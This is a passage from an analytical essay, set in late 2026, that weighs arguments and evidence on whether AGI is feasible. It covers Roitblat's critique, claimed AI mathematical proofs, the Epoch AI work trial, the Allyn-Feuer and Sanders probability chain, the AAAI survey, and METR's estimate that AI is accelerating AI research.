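Roitblat gives the example of a 2024 trial that compared doctors' diagnoses with those of a language model working alone. The researchers had spent a lot of time refining the prompt for the model, while doctors who used the model wrote their own prompts in a few minutes. He thinks the trial measured the quality of the prompts.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an even clearer case, a system that the organisers entered in April 2026 and that scored 95.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Weeks earlier, leading models had scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3. The organisers had built as much human intelligence as possible into the software around the model, but no one could tell from the score alone that people had done most of the work.

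But Roitblat undervalues the one item on the machine's list, adjusting the parameters. This adjustment turns a network that produces gibberish into one that can write a legal summary, and nobody specifies the steps in between. One could draw up a similar list for a schoolchild, in which other people supply the language, the textbooks, the timetable and the exam questions, and the child contributes only changes in the brain.

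Roitblat distinguishes ordinary problems, where a solver can tell whether each step brings the goal closer, from *insight problems*, where nothing works until the solver finds a new way to look at the question. One example is a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off, whose remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes, each covering two squares. Trying arrangements one after another could take a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so no arrangement can work. The same reasoning applies to a board with a million squares on each side.

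He wrote in 2025 that current generative models could repeat insights they had found on the web but could not solve insight problems "for which there is no known answer". Faisal reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, had no published solution for a model to repeat.

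A mathematician worked with Claude on that proof, so it doesn't show what Claude contributed on its own. The cycle double cover conjecture is a clearer case, because OpenAI credits the solution to GPT-5.6 Sol. The conjecture concerns networks of points and lines that stay in one piece when any single line is removed. Since the 1970s mathematicians had suspected, but could not prove, that every such network has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. In a square with one diagonal, for example, the two triangles and the outer square do this.

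These results refute Roitblat's prediction, at least for mathematics. Finding a proof that had escaped specialists for decades is a good example of what he means by insight. The notation Astra invented is weaker evidence against his claim that people have to supply the representation.

Roitblat's broader point still holds in a narrower form. People had stated both mathematical problems precisely long before any machine tackled them, and a proof checker can check the answers. Roitblat contrasts such problems with ill-structured ones. For example, nobody has said exactly what problem Venice should solve as the sea rises, and even after the city installs barriers, nobody can prove that it chose well. A system would count against the rest of his claim only if it noticed a problem that nobody had set, framed it usefully and made progress that people recognised. Individual cases may already exist,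 but no test of this ability has produced results comparable to those in mathematics.

### The case that AGI already exists

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, think the critics ask too much. They argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. (Leon Bergen is not the Ben Bergen who ran the Turing tests described earlier.) They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account of the argument for the university, they think general intelligence need not be perfect, since no person is, and need not cover every subject, work like a brain or exceed human ability.

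They then assessed the evidence in three tiers, as they would for a person. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, along with competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They held that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The proofs of late 2026 arguably meet part of the third tier.

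They also answer Chollet. In a passage a commenter quotes in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they compare a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level with one who needed a single year. Both play equally well, so they argue that learning slowly doesn't make a system less intelligent. This is right about chess, where the task stays the same, but the argument is weaker for a job that changes every month, because the slow learner never catches up.

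Their strongest argument is that models and people should be held to the same standard. Critics who dismiss a model because it sometimes makes things up have to explain why false memories don't disqualify people. Some commenters on Daily Nous replied that the errors differ in kind. One wrote that a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of an answer are shaky, while a language model's errors are unpredictable.

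Testers can measure something close to this by taking the questions of fact that a model fails to answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know". Suppose two models each fail to answer 400 out of 1,000 questions correctly. If one gives wrong answers to half of those and the other to a twentieth, the first gives 200 false answers and the second 20.

So a user can't tell from the number of right answers how far to trust a model. Mitchell makes the related complaint that AI systems often can't determine when to be confident in an answer and that most benchmarks report only accuracy.

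The evidence in the *Nature* article has a larger gap, because none of the three tiers requires learning an unfamiliar job. Conversations, olympiad papers and hard exam questions all come from someone else and take minutes or hours. People with ordinary abilities also start unfamiliar jobs, learn from their mistakes and become useful within a few months, which is one of the most general things people do.

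### What "understanding" adds

Several philosophers objected that Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour alone. On Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin cited the giant lookup table, which would give good answers with no intelligence. He accepts that nobody could build it, but says it shows that very different processes can produce the same outputs. When another person talks sensibly, we know that a human brain produced the words, and this is part of our evidence that they think as we do. Maudlin compares this judgement to seeing fruit in a shop and assuming it was grown, which is reasonable until we learn that somebody nearby manufactures convincing fakes.

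He is right that the origin of behaviour is relevant evidence. But no table of feasible size could do what current models do, so the table gives us little reason to doubt that these models are intelligent. A doubter needs to describe a process that fits inside a real machine, handles new problems well and still deserves to be called unintelligent.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that language models work by a known statistical process that predicts the next token, and that this explains their behaviour without any mention of understanding. He thinks establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's cognitive behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can account for.

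No computer could meet that standard, because its program and inputs always account for its outputs. People would also fail it if neuroscience could fully explain their behavior, but nobody would conclude that they had never understood anything. The phrase "it predicts tokens" describes what training rewards, but not the procedure the model learned for predicting them. Similarly, knowing that natural selection rewards leaving offspring doesn't explain how an owl finds a mouse in the dark.

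In Roitblat's more careful version of the worry, inferring general reasoning from a test score is a logical fallacy, because the solver might have used a trick that works only on that test. For ARC puzzles, he suggests that people could label every pattern in advance, so that the model merely reports their answers. A 30-by-30 grid in ten colours has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible colourings, so nobody could do this grid by grid, though Roitblat expects the test's constraints to leave far fewer. Narrow methods have had some success on these puzzles. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

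We can't deduce a system's method from its score, but evidence can make one explanation much more likely than another. Testers can use new problems, reword them, add irrelevant details and check whether what the system has learned carries over to a different setting. Each variation that the system handles correctly rules out some of the tricks it might have been using.

This also suggests that we say people understand something to explain how they will behave in cases that nobody has listed. A nurse who understands why a drug is dangerous with alcohol will object to a cough syrup that contains alcohol, even if no rule mentions the syrup, while a nurse who has only memorised the rules won't. A machine that handled such cases as reliably as the first nurse, including by recognising when it didn't know, would lack nothing that AGI requires. People may also use "understanding" to mean something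 that involves conscious experience or a process like our own. Whether a machine could have either is a real question, but AGI as defined here doesn't depend on the answer.

Reliability on new problems is a demanding standard, though, and a benchmark with a fixed format tests only a small part of it.

### Trying the models at real work

Mitchell argues that benchmarks test separate tasks, while most jobs require people to see how tasks fit together and to adapt as things change. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Mitchell writes that ten years later, AI has replaced no radiologists and there is a shortage of them.

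*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial that came closer than most benchmarks to testing a job. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

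Most of the faults Hong describes are faults of judgement. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that can't recognise when someone else's report is better than its own will have difficulty improving without supervision.

The trial involved one employer, and most adults would also fail to meet its standards, so it doesn't show that the models fall below the median person, the level that Burnell and colleagues use. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that AI now outperforms people at most paid work. The 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores also supports Mitchell's view that such scores poorly predict performance on the job.

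The trial and the year's other results make both extreme positions hard to defend. The case for an unbridgeable gap was strongest when critics could name something that machines would never do. Roitblat's example was having new insights, which machines now do in mathematics. Bender and Koller's was giving sensible advice about a situation that hadn't come up in the conversation, which chatbots now do every day. On ARC-AGI-3, which its makers designed to expose the difference between people and machines, the best score under the standard set-up rose from below 1% in May to 81% in December. Sceptics can still propose another barrier, but because these predictions failed, they need more evidence for it than the fact that no system has crossed it yet.

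The claim that the gap has *closed* fails because the best results come from problems that somebody else has stated clearly and whose answers a program can check. Performance drops when the work is open-ended or when the system has to judge its own output, and on some tests it depends heavily on the software around the model. Nobody knows how many of these weaknesses another year of development will remove. Repeating the Epoch AI trial with other employers and with jobs that last for months would be a good test, because a system that had closed the gap would still meet the standard after the details of the work changed.

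## How to judge feasibility: deadlines, budgets and chains of conditions

When critics call AGI infeasible, they can mean at least four things, and evidence that refutes one may leave the others standing.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever build AGI | A law of nature, or a proof that covers every possible method | A route that the law or proof doesn't cover |
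| Nobody will build it by a given date | Slow progress, or necessary steps that take many years | Progress fast enough to arrive in time |
| Present methods won't produce it | Failures that persist as systems grow | The same methods overcoming those failures |
| Nobody will build it at a price anyone would pay | Costs far above human wages that are barely falling | Costs falling quickly towards wages |

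The first claim implies the other three, but none of them implies the first. People switch between them anyway. Dettmers wrote that AGI will never happen, but his evidence about chips covers only a year or two. The 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues was about machine learning over the next few decades, but van Rooij later said "never". Landgrebe and Smith do mean "never", so the pace of progress can't support or refute their claim unless somebody builds AGI.

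The third claim is hard to test unless the critic says what counts as a present method. Suppose a critic predicted in 2023 that scaling language models would not lead to AGI. Reasoning training has since become standard, and the critic could call it either a new method or an extension of the old one. The fourth claim usually depends on a date as well, because the price of a given AI ability keeps falling.

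### Ten conditions for 2043

The most explicit numerical case is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which combines a deadline with a price. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI, and they wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy competition. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. A machine that matched people at every cognitive task but cost $100 an hour would be an AGI by this report's definition but would not meet theirs.

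They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had been met. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
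| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | 0.7% |
| Nor does AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| Nor do wars | 70% | 0.5% |
| Nor do pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| Nor do economic depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

*Algorithms* must be able to learn almost any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this likely but not certain, because 20 years is a short time and AI researchers have often been too optimistic about the pace of progress. They considered forecasts above 60% reasonable.

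*Learning speed.* A program can play millions of games of Go quickly because a computer can simulate the board and score the result. It can practise driving or nursing that way only if the simulation is very accurate. Otherwise, it has to learn partly from real events, which are slow and expensive. If each attempt depends on the consequences of the last, running more copies doesn't help. Sanders said he struggled to imagine a program becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on huge numbers of children at once. The later the algorithms are developed, the less time remains for this training.

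*Running cost.* This condition is the least likely on the list to be met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared the amount of computation a brain does with the price of chips, and concluded that software and hardware together would have to become about 100,000 times more efficient.

Robots have to compete with human bodies, which repair themselves, last for decades and use little energy. Sanders pointed out that remote-controlled robots are rare even though many people would operate one for a dollar an hour. If robots were good enough for most physical jobs, companies could already be using them with human operators.

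Even if one AGI were cheap, transforming the economy would take enough of them to do most of the world's work. Running such an enormous number would require many new chip factories and power stations.

*Delays.* The 70% for wars is the probability that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, not the probability of peace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that most wars, pandemics and depressions would not cause that long a delay. The exceptions they had in mind were events like a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

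### Is it fair to multiply?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that almost any argument that multiplies ten probabilities will end with a small number. Their ten have a geometric mean of 0.58 and a product of 0.4%. Ten factors of 0.8 give 11%, and ten of 0.9 give 35%. A person who thinks each condition "quite likely" could write down 0.7 or 0.9 without much thought, but ten factors of 0.7 give only 2.8%, a twelfth of the result for 0.9. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own figures but expected them to find it hard to get above 10%.

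Despite a common objection, the probabilities can be multiplied even if the conditions aren't independent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had estimated theirs this way, and that their 46% for chips and power was much higher than it would be in a world without AGI on the way. But such estimates are very hard to make well. To estimate the probability of cheap robots, a forecaster has to imagine a world that already has machines able to learn almost any job, including robot engineering, and work for $25 an hour, and their estimate of 60% seems low for that world.

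A more serious objection is that progress on some conditions can make up for a shortfall in others. A very efficient algorithm needs fewer chips, and a clever enough controller can get useful work out of a clumsy robot. One critic compared the essay's method to judging whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average by asking whether every one of them will be above average. If each quantity is as likely to be high as low, the sum is above average half the time, but all five are above average only one time in 32.

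Sanders again answered that the probabilities were conditional, but that doesn't meet the objection. In the critic's example the five quantities are independent, so their conditional probabilities equal their ordinary ones, and multiplying them still gives the wrong probability. The essay's conditions fall between the two cases. Cleverness can't remove the need for some chips, but how many are enough depends on how well the first three conditions turned out.

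The critic also thought the essay neglected one route, in which AI becomes good at AI research and then solves the remaining problems much faster than people would. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had considered parallel routes and thought their steps were general enough to cover them. They doubted that AI would speed up its own development much. Sanders suggested that this was the main disagreement, and the critic agreed.

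Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also gave transformative AGI a much higher chance of arriving after 2043. So their argument depends heavily on the deadline, and anyone who cites it to show that AGI is infeasible in general has misread it.

### The first three conditions in late 2026

More than three years into the essay's twenty-year period, nobody has met its condition on algorithms. Current models don't build on what they learn at work as a new employee does, and none of them met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. But they have done enough since 2023, including finding new mathematical proofs, to justify a probability well above 60% that someone will meet the condition in the remaining 17 years.

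Learning speed has become much less of an obstacle for work done at a computer, but the original worry about the physical world remains, roughly as Sanders expected. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person to learn unfamiliar games, and AI systems can practise mathematics and programming on a huge scale. Waymo's cars, however, still misread a freeway closure after covering hundreds of human lifetimes of driving.

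The essay's 16% for running cost now looks much too low, at least for cognitive work. The critic read its figures as implying that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ useful FLOP per second. At the chip prices used earlier to estimate the cost of a lifetime's learning, 10²¹ FLOP per second would cost about $1.6 million an hour in chips alone, 65,000 times the $25 limit. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵, the chips would cost about $1.60 an hour. Whether the condition is met therefore depends on which estimate is closer to what a machine needs. The critic noted that programs already matched people on many measurable vision tasks while using far less computation than the high estimate suggests. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had never assumed that an AGI must simulate neurons precisely.

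Even on the high estimate, the gap may close before 2043. Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls at least ninefold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold improvement takes a little over five years. But the rate applies to abilities that models already have, and Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 still cost several times what the human testers were paid.

Updating these three conditions changes the answer less than one might expect, because seven others remain. The changes in the table are cumulative, so each row includes those above it.

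| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Treat algorithms, learning speed and running cost as certain | 10% |
| Leave out robots, which a purely cognitive AGI doesn't need | 17% |
| Reduce each of the five risks of delay to 5% | 36% |
| Treat chips and power as certain | 77% |

These rows show that the estimates for the later conditions can't stay fixed while those for the earlier ones improve, though none of the rows is a forecast. If the software were ready by 2030, a war or a depression would have to delay AGI by 13 years to make it miss the deadline, so the estimated risk of that should be lower too. A single probability for each condition leaves out this effect because it doesn't depend on when the earlier conditions were met.

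### What 76% of researchers doubted

Critics of AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers. Its presidential panel on the future of the field reported the results in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Most respondents (76%) said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to an online note by Teun van der Weij, 475 people answered the survey, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

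This is good evidence that many researchers in early 2025 thought something was missing from the methods of the time. It doesn't show how many of them thought AGI infeasible, because "very unlikely" was the right answer both for someone who expected a new learning method to produce AGI by 2035 and for someone who thought nobody would ever build it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% saw a large role for symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, in any system that approached human reasoning, so many of the doubters evidently had another route in mind.

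The question also set no deadline and left respondents to decide what "current" and "scaling up" covered. Companies had only just begun to train models on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, so two people with the same expectations about that method could have answered differently if they disagreed about whether the question included it. People sometimes also quote the result that 77% would put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, but that result is about what researchers should aim for, not what they can achieve.

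### Forecasts for 2027

Some forecasters now expect something close to AGI within about a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) belong to the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

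These dates have moved quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's dates changed only slightly in August, when Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, still gave only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

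The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), also explains how the group gets from present systems to a date. The group had relied on METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. They admitted that nobody knew what length of task corresponds to replacing a programmer, or whether any finite length does. They came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds programmers up. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the forecaster estimates how long that gain takes to double. After one doubling they work twice as fast as without AI, after two doublings three times as fast, and after three doublings five times as fast. The forecaster continues until the speed-up reaches the level expected of a fully automated programmer. The method depends on the assumption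 that the doublings continue, and the forecaster still has to choose that level.

The November forecasts rest mainly on new evidence from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

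Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

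METR was confident that faster growth in computation didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which puts the real world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

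The estimate is important evidence against Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's doubts about AI speeding up AI, but much weaker evidence for a date in 2027. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a lot of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. AI was already improving fastest on those tasks, while Epoch AI's trial found its main weaknesses in choosing ideas and judging results. Better scores may also become less informative, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

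A forecast of 2027 also depends on a chain of conditions. METR's estimate has to be roughly right, most of the acceleration has to come from AI, the acceleration has to continue, and skill at well-specified tasks has to carry over to research judgement. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. Other routes to the same result could raise that figure, as they could Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. Lifland and colleagues warn that their modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. They moved their forecasts this far in three months, largely because of one report about one company, so they should probably expect to move them again.

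The forecasts and the AAAI survey contradict each other less directly than they seem to. The survey question covered one method and had no deadline, while the forecasts set a date but allow any method, including those AI discovers. Scaling could fail to produce AGI but still produce an AI system that discovers the missing methods.

### Do partial obstacles add up?

A critic can accept that no single obstacle is fatal and still argue that several of them together are. Solomon Shalom Lijo proposed a "compound infeasibility thesis" of this kind in 2026. Lijo thinks the debate over van Rooij and colleagues' proof has reached an impasse because each side argues about one obstacle at a time. The thesis combines four:

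- the energy and computation that AI needs
- the long development and accumulated culture through which people learn
- the ability to apply an understanding of cause and effect, gained through having a body, to new situations
- the lack of any general account of what *exceeding* human intelligence would consist of

Lijo claims that these obstacles jointly rule out building a system that matches and exceeds human general intelligence with current kinds of machine learning in less than ten years. Lijo explicitly doesn't claim that AGI is impossible in principle. The fourth obstacle doesn't apply to AGI as defined here, because it only has to match people.

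The central premise is that any plausible way to reduce one obstacle makes at least one other worse. If that is true, answering each objection separately doesn't answer the combined argument. Some remedies do work this way. Developers who run short of text can train larger models on the same text repeatedly, but that takes more computation. They can also give a model experience of the physical world, but then they need robots and a lot of time.

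The word "any" makes the premise too strong, because several of the obstacles come partly from the same weakness, that current systems learn so little from each example. A better learning method could therefore reduce several of them at once. By the rules of thumb given earlier, the computation for a training run grows with the square of the number of tokens when the model grows in step with the data. A method that reached the same ability with a tenth of the text and a model a tenth of the size would need a hundredth of the computation, and therefore much less money and power. Learning more from each example would also help with rare events and unfamiliar jobs.

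The chance of overcoming every obstacle depends heavily on how the obstacles are related. Suppose there are four, and developers have an even chance of overcoming each. If the four are unrelated, the chance of overcoming them all is about 6%. If all four have the same cause, one discovery removes them together and the chance is 50%. If every remedy for one makes another worse, the chance could be well below 6%. A list of obstacles is therefore little help in judging feasibility until someone has worked out which of these cases applies.

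Obstacles also reinforce one another when work has to pass through each of them in turn. Thomas Kwa of METR discusses a strict bottleneck in AI research, where faster programming raises output only up to a limit set by everything else. If programming takes a share *p* of the time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, and people can't do anything else meanwhile, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

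If programming is half of a project's work (*p* = 1/2) and becomes 8 times as fast (*s* = 8), the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the project's speed, because the other half of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results, would take as long as before. A critic can then fairly say that impressive progress on one part changes little.

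But by the same formula, if AI then made the other half of the work eight times as fast too, the total speedup would jump from 1.8 to 8. Slow progress while a bottleneck remains is therefore a poor guide to progress afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR has so far seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Some parts of research, such as experiments that need a whole data centre for weeks, may still be hard to speed up.

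Lijo deserves credit for stating three results that would refute the thesis: a system that learns within roughly a set limit on the number of examples, a system that carries its skills over to new tasks without retraining, and a breakthrough in specifying and building intelligence that exceeds ours. Some of the evidence has already changed. Lijo cites AI systems' almost complete failure on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, but by December models had learned most of its games without any change to their parameters, which is at least a limited form of transfer without retraining. Learning an unfamiliar job over several months would be a much better test of such transfer, and no system has yet passed one.
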